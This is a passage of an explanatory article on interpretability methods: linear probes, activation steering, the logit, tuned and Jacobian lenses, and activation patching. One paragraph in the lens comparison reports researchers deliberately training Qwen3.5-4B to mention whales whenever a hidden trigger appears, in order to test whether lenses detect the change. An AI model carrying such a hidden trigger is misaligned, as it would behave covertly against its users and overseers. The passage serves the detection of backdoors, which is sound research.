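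Huang and colleagues then redesigned the prompts so that both versions contained guidance of equal length, one encouraging the model to rely on the mental shortcut in question and the other discouraging it. Average accuracy stayed between 94% and 99.8%, which they took as evidence that the models encode the biases.

The new design is better but does not justify that conclusion. In their examples, the discouraging version always contains the words "not reliably" and the encouraging version never does, so a probe could still succeed by detecting that phrase. An average accuracy of 99.8% over 80 layers also means that the early layers must still have been accurate, which was the warning sign in the original experiment. Testing the probes on reworded guidance would help show whether they depend on the phrase. Even then, the labels record which prompt the model received, not whether its answer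 was biased.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can pass all these controls and still find information that the model doesn't use to form its answer. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this by training models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They trained other models on the same amount of ordinary data, then probed both groups for tense on a separate set of sentences.

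For the simplest model, which adds up the vectors of a sentence's words, the probe's accuracy on tense was 82.2% when tense was useless for the task and 82.4% when it was useful. Across four models and three grammatical properties, the ordinary data never raised probe accuracy by more than 2.7 points. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, tense accuracy in the simplest model fell from 83.7% to 60.1%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. In an experiment with artificial data, probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the task.

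These models were much smaller than today's, and the probes had a hidden layer. A language model trained to predict all kinds of text may also have a use for almost any property. That would make the problem worse for anyone studying a particular answer, because a probe could decode facts the model needs only for other prompts.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing the property and observing what happens to the model's behaviour. If $\hat{v}$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the simplest removal is

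$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

Other directions may still carry the property, so the researcher can train a new probe on $h'$, remove its direction too, and continue until no linear probe beats chance. If the model's predictions barely change, the model was not relying on the linearly readable form of the property at that layer. Elazar and colleagues applied amnesic probing to BERT, a model that fills in missing words, and found that a probe's accuracy on a property was not correlated with how much the property mattered for BERT's predictions.

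Removing a direction also deletes anything else that lies along it. When Liu removed the overthinking direction at layer 16, accuracy on the medical questions fell by 3.6 percentage points. Removing random directions raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average, so the drop was specific to the overthinking direction. But Liu could not tell whether that direction itself contributes to correct answers or only overlaps with others that do.

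### Decoding the steps of a known calculation

To test whether a model uses what a probe finds, it helps to know in advance which intermediate results to look for. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. The prompt gives a number $N$ from 0 to 999, a base $B$ from 2 to 30 and a digit position $D$, counting from zero on the right. The answer is

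$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

where $\lfloor\ \rfloor$ means rounding down and "mod" means taking the remainder after division. For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, the steps are $16^1 = 16$, then $255/16 \approx 15.9$, which rounds down to 15, and the remainder is 15. Three 10-layer models, trained from different random starting points, averaged 99.83% on combinations of numbers and bases that they had not seen.

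Darade and Thorat then fitted linear regressions to predict each step from the activations. They measured success with $R^2$, the share of a quantity's variation that the prediction explains. As a baseline, they made the same predictions directly from $N$, $B$ and $D$.

| Quantity | Best location | $R^2$ from activations | $R^2$ from the raw inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B^D$ | Token for $D$, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
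| $N/B^D$ | Token for $D$, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| $N/B^D$, rounded down | Token for $D$, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | Second output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The quantities appear in the order in which someone would calculate them, and the raw inputs explain them much less well. Even so, there is reason to doubt that the model works out the quotient at the token for $D$ and sends it to the output, because probes could already decode the intermediate quantities to a substantial degree in untrained networks. At the token for $D$, training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect score for $B^D$, but at most 33% for the quotients.

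The first causal test blocked the output positions from reading the token for $D$. Blocking this at layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, but blocking it at layers 1 to 9 cut accuracy to 35%. The output therefore depended mostly on what these positions read from the token in layers 1 to 3.

Darade and Thorat then used patching to test what the output positions read from the token for $D$. In each experiment, the source and destination runs differed in only one of the three inputs and had different correct answers. The researchers replaced what the output positions read from that token with what those positions would have read in the source run, and left everything else in the prompt unchanged. If the output positions were reading $N/B^D$ from the token, changing $N$ or $B$ in the source run should have changed the answer, but it never did. When only $D$ differed, the model switched to the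 source run's answer 99.84% of the time.

The token for $D$ thus supplies the output with the digit position, but this route does not use the quotient that can be decoded at the same token. A search for a small set of attention connections that could do the task alone gave consistent results. About 20% of the connections preserved 93.4% accuracy, and $N$, $B$ and $D$ mostly travelled separately to the output positions. The models might still calculate the quotient at the output positions, since Darade and Thorat did not work out how the inputs are combined there. Although the evidence comes from small models trained on a single task, it shows that a plausible sequence of accurate probes can suggest the wrong route.

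### Errors that researchers could decode but not correct

If a probe can predict a model's mistake, the probe's direction might help prevent it. The usual method is activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model generates its response. This had little success in two medical studies.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct 400 patient cases, 144 of which involved a hazard that required action. The model's responses flagged only 65 of the hazards (45%), but a probe at layer 23 separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. They concluded that there was a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions.

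That figure subtracts a detection rate from an AUC, although the two are on different scales. The detection rate also depended on a keyword search, and a better search raised it to 73%. More importantly, the AUC was already 0.964 at layer 0. The probe used the average activation over all the tokens in the prompt, so at that layer its input contained little more than information about which words were in the prompt. The cases also came from two sources, and 66% of those written by a physician were hazards, compared with 6% of the real patient messages. A classifier that only distinguished the two sources would therefore reach an AUC of about 0.83. The probe shows that the hazard label is predictable from the text, but it is weak evidence that the model recognised the hazards and failed to act.

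Basu and colleagues steered the model with the average difference between hazards it had detected and hazards it had missed. At low strength, this corrected 5 of the 79 misses and spoiled 5 of the 65 correct detections. A random vector of the same strength corrected 7 and spoiled 7. At ten times the strength, the steering vector corrected 19 misses and spoiled 4 detections. These counts cover only the hazards, so they don't measure whether stronger steering also caused false alarms on harmless cases.

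Liu tested steering more thoroughly, with 29 combinations of vector, layer and strength on 1,273 medical questions. None reliably improved accuracy. Vectors aimed at particular kinds of error had almost no net effect, and a vector for the general difference between right and wrong answers lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. The interventions were still strong enough to change many answers, with 38–56% changing in three conditions that Liu examined in detail.

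### Does failed steering count against the probe?

Perhaps the probes were right and the steering was flawed. A probe only has to find a direction that separates two groups of activations, whereas steering has to correct a particular wrong response by adding the same vector whatever the activation already contains. In Basu and colleagues' study, the steering vector also differed from the direction that the hazard probe had found. Its cosine similarity with the average difference between hazardous and harmless cases was 0.50, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular. The steering changed only the last token's activation, while the probe had read an average over all tokens.

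Liu found some support for this reply. A small neural network, trained on the same labels to choose a different adjustment for each activation, raised accuracy by 2.8 points. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong. The activations and labels must have contained some usable information that the fixed vectors missed. But this doesn't show that the probe's direction was right, because the network could change the activations in other ways.

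Liu's overthinking probe used the last token of the finished response. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, its balanced accuracy was only 54.4%. The signal emerges as the model writes, so it may be a consequence of the error, in which case steering along it would not correct the error. Liu also tried steering vectors taken from the end of the prompt, but they did not help either.

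A failed intervention is more informative when the same method works in a case where it should. Liu used the same code to make a model refuse borderline requests, and refusals rose from 4 to 9 out of 50. This shows that the code worked, but refusing is a much simpler change than repairing a chain of medical reasoning. The digit experiment had a better check, because the patch that had no effect when $N$ or $B$ differed almost always changed the answer when $D$ differed. A faulty intervention therefore probably doesn't explain the null results.

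Successful steering also needs to be compared with steering along random directions. When Huang and colleagues steered Llama against judgement biases, their learned direction lowered the bias score by 0.121 and random directions lowered it by 0.111. This difference is well within chance, so the drop is not evidence that the model uses the direction their probes found.

### What low accuracy means

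Low accuracy means the researcher did not find a linear readout of this label at this layer and position with this amount of data, but the information may still be there.

If a probe doesn't find the information, more training data may reveal it. In the emotion study, accuracy rose from 58.7% with 80 training examples per emotion to 63.6% with 320. The information may also be at another position. Liu's overthinking signal, for example, was much weaker at the end of the prompt than at the end of the response. Or the information may not be encoded linearly, as when correctness depends on whether two features agree.

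A researcher can make a negative result more convincing by training a second probe on the same activations for something that should be present, such as the landmark's name. If that probe works and the one for the city does not, a coding mistake or an unsuitable position is a less likely explanation for the failure. Plotting accuracy against the number of training examples shows whether more data would help. A probe with a hidden layer can test for a nonlinear readout, but it needs a control task of its own, because the probe itself may have learned to work out the city from the landmark.

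## Reading a middle layer through the output vocabulary

The logit lens needs no training, so it cannot memorise landmarks as a linear probe can, but it detects only answers already in the output layer's format. Two later variants, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, transform the activation before decoding it. All three methods rank the vocabulary, but the top-ranked word means something different in each.

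### Leaving out the remaining layers

Let $h_\ell$ be the residual-stream vector entering layer $\ell$ at the answer position. Each remaining layer adds its attention output $a_k$ and its MLP output $m_k$, so the vector after the last layer $L$ is

$$h_{\text{final}} = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

The model's output probabilities are $\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_{\text{final}}))$, where $W_U$ is the unembedding. The logit lens drops the sum and keeps everything else:

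$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020).

Suppose the residual stream has only three numbers, and the unembedding rows are $u_{\text{Rome}} = (3, 0, 0)$ and $u_{\text{Paris}} = (0, 3, 0)$. Normalisation divides the vector by its root mean square, the square root of the average of its squared numbers. The table shows invented values for the Colosseum prompt.

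| Point in the network | Vector | Rome's logit | Paris's logit | Probability of Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After an early layer | (1, 1, 5) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| After a middle layer | (3, 1, 5) | 2.6 | 0.9 | 85% |
| After the last layer | (5, 1, 1) | 5.0 | 1.0 | 98% |

In the first row, the squares 1, 1 and 25 average 9, so the root mean square is 3. Dividing the vector by 3 and multiplying by the unembedding rows gives each city a logit of 1.

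The third number contributes nothing to either logit. Suppose that after the early layer it is 5 on every Rome prompt and −5 on every Paris prompt. A linear probe could then identify the city perfectly, while the lens would give each city 50% on every prompt. The lens gives Rome a higher probability than Paris only after later layers have used the third number to increase the first.

The third number affects the probabilities because normalisation divides by the size of the whole vector. If it were 1 instead of 5 in the middle row, the lens would give Rome 96% instead of 85%, even though nothing about Rome or Paris had changed.

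### Why readings usually improve with depth

The closer a layer is to the output, the fewer updates the logit lens leaves out. After the final layer it leaves out none, so its prediction matches the model's output. This does not explain why readings from the middle layers make sense. A model could perform the same computation while rotating its residual stream at every layer, and the lens would then produce nonsense until the end.

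*interpreting GPT* gives two reasons why models tend not to do this. Layers add to the residual stream, so information keeps its form unless a layer changes it. Training usually also includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, which favours many small changes over one large one.

In the largest version of GPT-2, the top token often changed through the layers from nonsense, to a word of the right kind, to the model's final guess. After "GPT-3, an aut", for example, the top completion was "autoreceptor" before it became "autoregressive". The readings converge on the model's output even when it is wrong. After "model with 175", the top token went from "million" to a comma, although the text continued with "billion".

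### Ranks, probabilities and restricted candidates

The simplest report lists the top token at each layer, but this hides near misses. The answer's rank distinguishes a city in third place from one in thirty-thousandth. Scaling all the logits by the same factor, which changed Rome's probability from 85% to 96%, also leaves rank unchanged. Probabilities show how far ahead the top token is, but they are harder to compare between layers.

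When a question has fixed candidates, a researcher can apply the softmax to their logits alone:

$$p(\text{Rome}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{Rome}}}}{e^{z_{\text{Rome}}} + e^{z_{\text{Paris}}}}$$

A softmax restricted to the candidate answers, like the logit difference, leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. If Rome has a logit of 1, Paris −2 and the comma 12, the restricted softmax gives Rome 95%, although its probability over the full vocabulary is below 0.002%. Reporting the candidates' ranks as well would show that neither city is close to the top.

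The researcher also has to decide which tokens count as the answer. A vocabulary may contain several versions of "Rome", with and without a capital letter or a leading space, and these can lower one another's rank. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, avoided this by merging tokens that differed only in capitals, spacing, punctuation or plural endings.

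### Token bias and the tuned lens

The logit lens assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the output layer, so that "Rome" has the same direction in both. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) showed that this assumption often failed in models of the time. On one sample text, the lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token.

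They also found that the lens systematically favours some tokens. They averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text, once using the lens at a given layer and once using the model's final output. An unbiased lens would give the same averages as the final output. They measured the gap using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The equivalent gap between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B was only 0.0068 bits.

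One cause of the bias is that the lens leaves out the sum of what the later layers add. If they add a similar vector on every prompt, omitting it shifts every reading in the same direction. The lens might then rank Rome above Paris at layer 20 for a prompt about the Eiffel Tower as well as one about the Colosseum. The bias also makes changes between readings predictable, unlike changes in a rational belief responding to evidence. If the lens always gives a token too low a probability at layer 20, that probability will predictably rise later.

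The tuned lens adds a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

The vector $b_\ell$ stands in for the average of the missing updates, and $A_\ell$ converts the layer's coordinates into those of the output layer. Researchers train both to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's predictions and the model's final output. Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the output better. It also relied on features similar to the model's. When they removed the directions that most influenced the lens at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89.

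### How a trained lens can skip ahead

Training a lens to match the final output creates a different problem, because the lens can then predict an answer that the model has not yet worked out. Suppose a model has to complete "The color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", and a middle layer has represented Mars and the request for a colour but has not yet combined them. The tuned lens can add their separate effects. The representation of Mars raises the scores of "red" and "rover", the request for a colour raises "red" and "blue", and "red" gets the highest total. Training rewards this prediction because it matches the final output.

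Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found this behaviour in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a question about the colour of Mars, the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network onwards. Intermediate concepts such as "Mars" sometimes appeared lower down, but predictions of the output displaced them.

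Belrose and colleagues argued that training on the model's output, instead of the correct answer, does not reward the lens for learning more than the model has learned. This makes the lens less likely to produce answers the model never reaches, but it can still produce the model's answer too early, which is a serious flaw when the purpose is to find where the answer forms.

A lens can also predict better for reasons unrelated to the prompt. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens did. When Gurnee and colleagues removed $b_\ell$, a vector that is the same for every prompt, the two lenses gave almost identical readings. The tuned lens's advantage at those layers therefore came from $b_\ell$.

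### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed the Jacobian lens in July 2026. It also inserts a matrix before the output layer, but the matrix comes from measuring how changes in an activation affect the output.

The calculation begins with a single prompt. Imagine adding a small vector $\delta$ to the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The final residual-stream vector then changes at that position and at later ones. If $\delta$ is small enough, the change at position $t'$ is approximately

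$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

The matrix of derivatives is called the Jacobian. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in number $i$ of the final vector for each unit added to number $j$ of the activation. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, can calculate this matrix directly.

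The next step is to average these matrices over many prompts $p$ and over every pair of positions where $t'$ is the same as $t$ or later:

$$J_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\sum_{t \leq t'} \frac{\partial h^{(p)}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h^{(p)}_{\ell,t}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of matrices in the sum.

Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to a model's training data. The result is one matrix per layer, which they apply to an activation before the usual output steps:

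$$\text{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens.

In the three-number example, suppose that raising the third number by 1 typically raises the first number of the final vector by 0.4 and lowers the second by 0.4. Then

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 1 & -0.4 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3\\-1\\5\end{pmatrix}$$

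The logit lens gave Rome a probability of 50% after the early layer, while the Jacobian lens gives it 97%. The Jacobian lens also gives Paris 97% for the Paris vector (1, 1, −5).

Averaging matters because a concept has different effects in different contexts. In a question about capitals, strengthening "Italy" makes "Rome" more likely, and in a question about languages it makes "Italian" more likely. A Jacobian from one prompt mixes these effects with the general tendency to say "Italy". Averaging over unrelated texts leaves mostly the general tendency.

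The average also has a connection to ordinary regression, as Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, showed. If the final vector were a function $f$ of the activation alone, and activations followed a Gaussian distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The left side is the average Jacobian, and the right side is the slope of the best linear prediction of the final vector from the activation. Under these conditions, the Jacobian lens would be much closer to the tuned lens than its causal definition suggests. But real activations are not exactly Gaussian, and the final vector also depends on other positions. A regression uses anything in the activation that correlates with what those positions contribute, while a derivative includes only effects that pass through the activation itself.

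In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the errors from the linear and Gaussian assumptions both grew with distance from the output, which may explain why the Jacobian lens performs poorly in early layers. They also found that a small share of position pairs dominated the lens's average. When they kept only the 20% of pairs with the largest Jacobians, the lens ranked a known intermediate concept in its top ten at 22.1 combinations of layer and position on average, up from 18.7.

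### Comparing the three lenses

In their appendices, Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six kinds of prompt, including two-step factual questions, arithmetic, rhyming poems and misspelled words. Each prompt requires an intermediate concept that appears in neither the input nor the predicted output, such as "Mars" in the question about colour. They counted a concept as recovered if it appeared among a lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer, and summarised the results over a range of $k$ values.

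| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Recovering the intermediate concept | Jacobian lens best on all six kinds of prompt, logit lens second overall, tuned lens last |
| Effect on the output of removing the lens's direction for the concept, on two-step questions | About twice as large for the Jacobian lens as for the other two |
| Matching the model's next-token prediction | Tuned lens best, Jacobian lens worst |

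The Jacobian lens did modestly better than the logit lens on two-step questions and on passages that evoke an unnamed concept, and substantially better on the other four kinds. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing from the poems or the evocative passages. At the positions tested, the next token was a line break or a full stop, so a lens that predicts the next token was unlikely to show the concept.

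The lenses rank in almost opposite orders in the first and third rows of the table, so no single lens is best. The intervention in the second row is more informative than recovery alone, because a lens could display a concept that the model does not use. Gurnee and colleagues also swapped one intermediate concept for another along each lens's directions. All three models they tested switched to the answer implied by the new concept substantially more often with the Jacobian lens.

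How the lenses compare also depends on depth. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, none gave meaningful readings. Between about 38% and 58% of the way through the model, the Jacobian lens began to recover intermediate concepts that the logit lens mostly missed. From about 62% to 92%, the logit lens recovered many of them too. In the last few layers, all three lenses converged on the next token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the Jacobian lens as showing what a model is computing instead of what it will predict, but that distinction does not hold in these last layers.

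The Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens also depends on the model. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gave three models the instruction "Think of a specific sport, but don't say its name". At a middle layer of one model, the Jacobian lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens showed punctuation fragments at about 0.001. In another model, Huginn-0125, the logit lens also identified the right word, though weakly. The first model's middle layers seem to use different coordinates from its output layer, while the coordinates in Huginn's middle and output layers seem much closer.

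### Why unspoken concepts appear

An outside review that Anthropic commissioned offers an explanation for why derivatives of the output can reveal a concept that the model is not about to produce. When a model processes a name like "Colosseum", it retrieves facts about it before it is clear which ones the text will require. Later layers might use "Rome" to name the city, choose a language or predict the subject of the next paragraph. A consistent direction for "Rome" at each layer lets all of them use the same information.

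In some contexts, one of those uses is to say "Rome". The direction that makes the word more likely on average should therefore be close to the direction that represents the concept. Including later positions helps because "Rome" is unlikely to come immediately after "Colosseum" but may well come a few words later. A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, so it mostly leaves out the further associations that a large increase in "Rome" would trigger.

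The same explanation implies that the lens is more likely to miss a concept that only one later component uses, because the model is less likely to store it in the shared direction. The lens can also fail when a concept has no single-token name. The Jacobian lens displayed "black" and "ext" in a scenario involving blackmail, and "phot" in a question about photosynthesis. Gurnee and colleagues built directions for whole words by averaging activations from passages that stopped just before the word. These directions recovered "blackmail" and "photosynthesis", but they sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

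Even a readable list of words doesn't show how the words relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might mean that the model has computed how many legs a spider has, or only that it has represented three related ideas. Other lists make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether those reflect noise or real content that has no recognisable name.

Petrowitsch and colleagues found a related problem in Qwen3.5-4B. They trained the model to mention whales when a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt, extracted the main directions in which training had changed its weights, and converted these into tokens. Switching from the logit lens to the Jacobian lens improved the median rank of the best whale-related word across layers 8 to 31 from 48 to 7. But in a list that combined those layers, the best whale-related word fell from 28th to 43rd, because the Jacobian lens raised the same unrelated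 tokens at many layers. A word that appears at many layers is therefore not necessarily a real signal.

A refinement called the J++-lens put a whale-related word first in the combined list. It averages the Jacobians within groups of similar activations, then uses questions with known intermediate steps to decide how much each group should count. This experiment applied the lenses to changes in the model's weights, so it is only indirect evidence of how they perform on activations, but it supports the commissioned review's advice to use the Jacobian lens for generating hypotheses and to expect some false positives.

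### A replication on GPT-2

An independent replication on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million) seemed to contradict Anthropic's results. The experimenter measured how highly each lens ranked the token that the model would predict next. On GPT-2 small, the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested. On GPT-2 medium, it did better at 22 of 23 layers, and the other was almost a tie. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 passages instead of 30 did not change the outcome on GPT-2 small.

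However, matching the next token was also the Jacobian lens's weakest task in Sonnet 4.5. The two results agree, but neither shows whether the lens recovers unspoken intermediate steps. Testing that would require questions that GPT-2 can answer and whose intermediate concepts are known.

A second comparison used tokens one to five places ahead, which is closer to the method's purpose, and the Jacobian lens did worse there too. This is evidence against using it to predict a small model's text, but the words that an activation makes more likely across many contexts need not be the ones that follow in a particular passage. Belrose and colleagues also noted that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, so the Jacobian lens may have little to correct in that model. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether their findings extend to smaller models.

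The replication also showed that common tokens can distort a comparison of ranks. Part of each token's score was the same for every prompt, and this part correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. After the experimenter subtracted it, the median rank at the first layer went from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens. The logit lens still did better, but much of its apparently good performance had come from favouring common tokens.

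In another test, the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of the entries in $J$, and the Jacobian lens seemed to win at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine tokens came first across 60 prompts, and all were generic filler such as commas and spaces. A comparison of lenses should therefore include a baseline that ignores the prompt and ranks tokens by frequency, and the researcher should also look at the top tokens themselves.

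### Early, late and missing readings

Suppose layer 10 of 32 is the earliest layer where a lens ranks "Rome" first. With the logit lens, this means the activation already points in Rome's output direction. The researcher still needs to check that "Paris" ranks first on the Eiffel Tower prompt, since a biased lens could rank "Rome" first on both prompts. With the tuned lens, it means the model's answer is predictable from layer 10, though the model may not have worked it out yet. With the Jacobian lens, it means the activation contains something that tends to make the model say "Rome" now or later, which could be an association with the Colosseum rather than the answer.

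The logit lens shows when the answer becomes readable through the output vocabulary, which may be well after the model has the information it needs. In one test in *interpreting GPT*, the prompt included "when people say plasma" and later repeated "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked poorly until the last few layers. Because the word was in the prompt, the model must have kept the information in some other form. If the lens consistently ranks the right city first from layer 28 onwards, the answer has formed by layer 28, but it may have formed earlier. Patching can also change the answer at layers before the lens shows it.

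A concept's absence from the top tokens is the weakest evidence a lens provides, because the model may still be using the concept. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to predict the next word of a passage that required an adjective. It answered "unacceptable", yet neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared among the Jacobian lens's top tokens. When they asked which part of speech would come next, adjective-related words appeared at three positions in the same passage. The model had used the grammatical category in both cases, but the category appeared in the lens only when the model was asked to name it.

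The Jacobian lens captures only a small part of an activation. When Gurnee and colleagues reconstructed activations from small sets of the lens's token directions, usually no more than 25, these accounted for at most 10% of the variation at any layer. This part can still strongly affect the model's output. When they asked the model to think of an item and name it, replacing this part of one concept's representation with another's put the new item among the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same strength. This test favours the lens because it involves naming things, and other uses of a concept may depend more on the rest of the activation.

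A lens may also miss concepts that are present in the early layers. *R-Lens* changes how backpropagation handles normalisation and the MLP blocks, to reduce the errors that build up between the early layers and the output. In the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", R-Lens found "Japan" at the token "sushi" by layer 2, while the Jacobian lens found it only at layer 14. At "Verona", R-Lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, where the Jacobian lens ranked it below 1,000th. Removing R-Lens's directions for intermediate concepts also reduced accuracy more than removing the Jacobian lens's directions did in nearly all the models tested. In the smallest models, R-Lens recovered concepts no better than the Jacobian lens.

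As with a probe, failing to find "Rome" tells the researcher more if the same lens recovers something comparable, such as "Italy", from the same layer and position. The researcher can then say that "Rome" is not yet in a form this lens can detect, though a probe might still decode it.

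## Patching activations and interpreting the recovery curve

Linear probes and the logit lens don't show whether the model uses the information they detect. Activation patching tests this. The recovery score is simple to calculate, but a high or low value can have several explanations.

### Scoring a patch

The Colosseum prompt is the source and the Eiffel Tower prompt is the destination. To score a patch, we need the logit difference (Rome minus Paris) from three runs: the source run, the destination run, and a second destination run with one saved source activation copied in.

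The recovery score is the share of the gap between the two original runs that the patch closes:

$$R = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{destination}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{source}} - \text{LD}_{\text{destination}}}$$

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* normalises the logit difference in this way, as do Thavarasa and Sukumar. A score of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and 1 means it reproduced the source run's preference for Rome. The score is negative if the patch pushes the model further towards Paris, and above 1 if the preference for Rome becomes stronger than in the source run.

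Suppose the logit difference is +4 in the source run, −2 in the destination run and +1 after the patch. Recovery is then (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.50. If we score the same patch by Rome's probability, counting only the two cities, the three values are 98%, 12% and 73%, and recovery is about 0.71. The table also includes two other patches between the same runs.

| Logit difference after the patch | Probability of Rome | Recovery in logits | Recovery in probability | Does the answer change to Rome? |
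|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 0.17 | 0.17 | no |
| +1 | 73% | 0.50 | 0.71 | yes |
| +3 | 95% | 0.83 | 0.97 | yes |

The rows are two logits apart, so each step adds 0.33 to recovery measured in logits. Measured in probability, the first step adds 0.54 and the second adds 0.26. If we count only changed answers, the first step accounts for the whole increase.

When logit difference, probability and accuracy disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so it can shift the logit difference by a fixed amount. The same two-logit shift might raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda consider accuracy more suitable for a final check of whether the model still answers correctly.

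A search that measures probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. On the sentences about Mary and John, two attention heads in GPT-2 small lower the right name's score. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, the destination run gave that name an average probability of only 0.03, so patching could lower that average by at most 0.03. The search flagged heads whose effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which put the threshold for a harmful head at about −0.027. One of the two heads scored −0.022, so the search missed it. The search found both heads when it used the logit difference, which has no such floor.

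A small gap between the two original runs also makes the score unstable, because the score divides by that gap. If the two cities are almost equally likely on both prompts, a tiny change can produce a score of 5 or −5. When averaging over many pairs, it is safer to average the numerators and denominators separately before dividing, or to exclude pairs with tiny gaps.

### The recovery curve

The simplest search replaces the entire residual-stream vector at one position, one layer at a time. The invented values below show a typical result for a 32-layer model, assuming the two landmark names have the same number of tokens.

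| Where the patch is made | Recovery at "of" | Recovery at the landmark's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Before layer 10 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Before layer 18 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Before layer 22 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Before layer 28 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| After layer 32 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The experiment's design determines the values in the top and bottom rows. Both prompts end in "of", so patching that position before layer 1 replaces a vector with an identical copy and changes nothing. After layer 32, the output at the answer position depends only on the vector there, so patching it reproduces the source run's output exactly. Recovery of 1 at the answer position in the last layers is therefore not evidence about how the model works. At the landmark, the earliest patch is equivalent to changing the name in the prompt, and the latest has no effect on the answer because no attention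 heads remain to carry the information to the answer position.

The rise from 0.15 to 0.96 shows when information about the landmark reaches the answer position. When we patch "of" before layer 18, later attention heads still read "Eiffel Tower" from the rest of the destination prompt and bring in information that favours Paris. By layer 28, little of this information is left to fetch. Agarwal's experiments with capital cities showed the same exchange between the two positions.

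A rise in the recovery curve does not show that the model computed the answer in the layers where the rise occurs. The model may have computed it earlier at another position, as Gemma-3-4B did in Thavarasa and Sukumar's number comparison.

Recovery can also be high before the model has formed the answer. Suppose attention has moved several facts about the Colosseum to the answer position, but no layer has yet picked out the city. Patching at this point copies those facts into the destination run, where the remaining layers can use them to produce "Rome". Similarly, in the three-number sums that Mamidanna and colleagues studied, a recovery curve at the last token should rise when the numbers reach that token, before the model adds them.

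*Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes where information becomes causally effective during a run from which weights produce it. Activation patching identifies the former, which may be a point where the model routes or combines signals. Finding the weights requires separate evidence. A first step is to patch the attention and MLP outputs separately at the layers where the curve rises.

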